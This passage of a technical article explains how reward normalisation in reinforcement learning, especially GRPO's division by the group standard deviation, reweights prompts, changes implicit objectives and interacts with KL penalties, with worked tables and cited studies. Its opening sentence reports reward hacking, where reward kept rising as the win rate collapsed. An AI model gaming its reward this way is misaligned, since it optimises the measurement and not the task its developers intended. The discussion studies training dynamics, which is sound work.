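With the raw score, the reward kept rising while the win rate collapsed, which is typical of reward hacking. The second and fifth rows are both positive affine transformations at any given moment, so without a penalty they would have the same optimum. But the full range of a set of scores is usually several times its standard deviation, so rescaling by the range makes the KL penalty several times stronger relative to the reward. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1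 also improved the win rate.

The penalty may not explain the whole difference, since smaller rewards also make the critic easier to train. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that much of the benefit comes from a stable critic.

### Group normalisation in GRPO

Dividing all rewards by one constant is safe without a penalty term. If the divisor varies between prompts, the training objective gives some prompts more weight than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for training language models to reason, does this at every update. It samples a group of G answers to a prompt and replaces each answer's reward Rᵢ with

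Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model's success rate on the prompt is p. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the direction of the average update, which increases p. In a large group, the standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it multiplies the update by

1/√(p(1 − p))

This weight is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or 0.99. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias because very hard and very easy questions get extra weight.

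The weight is also the derivative of 2·arcsin√p, so GRPO maximises the average of 2·arcsin√p over prompts instead of the average success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives similar results for other algorithms. Training only on sampled correct answers approximately maximises log p, and dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation approximately maximises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that methods for adjusting the advantages Aᵢ implicitly maximise a substitute reward of this kind.

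### The weights in groups of eight

Real groups are often small, and a group in which all answers are right or all are wrong contributes nothing. With Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, we can calculate the weights for G = 8:

| Success rate p | Very large group | Group of 8 | Group of 8, resampled until mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.01 | 10.1 | 2.6 | 34 |

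In a group of eight, the weight can't exceed √7 ≈ 2.6, because a single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of √7. At p = 0.01, about 92% of these groups contain no correct answer, and reaching 90% of the theoretical weight of 10 would take a group of about 200.

The last column applies if the program keeps sampling the same prompt until it gets both right and wrong answers. If it switches to a different prompt instead, the relative weights are those in the middle column. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) adds that among groups with both right and wrong answers, the group mean overstates the success rate on hard prompts. In such a group of eight, the mean is at least 12.5% because at least one answer is right, even if the true rate is 1%. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove this bias.

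In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) estimated the effect of dividing by the standard deviation across 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rates of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In very large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% would provide 24.7% of the training signal with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%.

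### When the weights change the optimum

If the model can answer every prompt perfectly, the weights don't affect the optimum. As Davis and Recht point out, any increasing function of p is highest at p = 1, so the best policy always answers every prompt correctly. The weights can still affect how quickly training approaches that optimum. Bay and Yearick simulated 6000 artificial prompts, each with its own parameter so that no prompt could interfere with another. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

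If prompts have to share limited capacity, the weights can change the optimum. Suppose a model can reach only two combinations of success rates on two equally common prompts:

| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average success | Sum of 2·arcsin√p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.305 | 1.97 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.290 | 2.14 |

The first policy is right more often, but GRPO with very large groups favours the second. With groups of eight, the smaller weights make GRPO favour the first. The group size can therefore decide which policy is optimal, even though engineers usually choose it based on compute and noise.

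Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, study a related conflict in pass@k training. On any single prompt, increasing pass@k also increases the ordinary success rate. But pass@k gives hard prompts more weight, and an update that helps them can reduce success on others because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. They prove that a single update can raise average pass@k while lowering the average success rate. Their proof uses the pass@k weights, which are small for very easy prompts, unlike GRPO's.

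With a KL penalty, dividing rewards by their standard deviation changes the optimum even for a model with unlimited capacity, because each prompt then has its own effective penalty weight β. If p is the success rate on a prompt, a correct answer's normalised reward exceeds a wrong one's by 1/√(p(1 − p)) instead of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that the success rate then follows a fixed-point iteration, in which each round's rate determines the reward gap for the next. With β = 5 and very large groups, a prompt that the reference model solves 1% of the time settles at a success rate of about 3.1% with normalisation, compared with 1.2% without it. For a prompt solved half the time, the rates are 60% and 55%.

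Liu and colleagues recommend not dividing by the standard deviation. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing each response's update by its length. Dividing by length scales each response differently. It makes the penalty per token ten times smaller for a wrong answer of 1000 tokens than for one of 100, so training discourages long wrong answers less. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers than GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison can't show how much dividing by the standard deviation matters by itself.

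### Graded rewards in small groups

With right-or-wrong rewards, a correct answer always gets a positive advantage if its group also contains a wrong one. Normalisation can cause a more serious problem when rewards can take more than two values. In a group of two, the normalised rewards are always +1 and −1 unless the two rewards tie, so beating the other answer by 1 point counts as much as beating it by 100.

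In the two-route game, suppose GRPO compares two episodes at a time. Version B1 always scores higher than A, so the agent learns to take B. Version B2 scores higher than A only when it scores 200, which happens a fifth of the time, so the agent learns to take A and gets 10 fewer points on average than B2 would give. In very large groups, the divisor hardly varies between groups, so the agent correctly learns to take B2.

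*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines rewards that depend on the other answers in the group, such as a bonus for diversity. In its calculations, dividing by the standard deviation can move the probabilities at which training settles by up to 0.19. Language models with 9 billion parameters, trained with groups of four and eight answers, ended within 0.01 of the predicted values.

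### DreamerV3 and agents that play many games

DreamerV3 normalises returns to keep the balance between reward and entropy similar across tasks. It divides the returns that train its policy by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, smoothed over time, but never by less than 1. This lets Hafner and colleagues use the same entropy weight, 0.0003, in all their domains. At any given time the divisor is the same for every state, so it doesn't favour some states over others, but the effective entropy weight changes with the spread of returns.

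If the rewards in the two-route game were 100 times as large, the percentile range would grow by the same factor and the optimal policy would stay the same. The minimum divisor of 1 prevents the agent from magnifying tiny differences that may be noise, but it also lets the entropy bonus outweigh very small rewards. If we divided the game's rewards by 100,000, the gap between the routes would be 0.0001, and the best policy would take B only 58% of the time.

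An agent that learns many games with one network needs a scale for each game, or the games with the largest scores dominate its training. If the agent maximises the sum of its normalised returns, its objective is

J₁/s₁ + J₂/s₂ + …

where Jᵢ is the expected score in game i and sᵢ is that game's divisor. If the network can play every game optimally, the divisors don't change the optimum. Otherwise, they determine which games the agent sacrifices for others.

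For example, suppose an agent can use its remaining capacity to gain either 10 points in Pong or 1000 points in Video Pinball. Video Pinball adds more to the raw sum. If rewards are divided by 10 in Pong and by 50,000 in Video Pinball, the gains become 1 and 0.02, so the agent improves at Pong. But researchers often judge agents by their mean human-normalised score. In van Hasselt and colleagues' comparison, the gap between human and random play is 35.3 points in Pong and 1411 in Video Pinball. The gains are worth 28 and 71 percentage points by this measure, so the agent should have chosen Video Pinball.

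Training with the evaluation's divisors would remove this mismatch, but the returns could still differ greatly in size and be hard to learn from. Divisors based on the agent's recent returns keep the sizes similar, but they change the objective during training. As scores in a game grow and spread out, the game's divisor increases and each further point counts for less.
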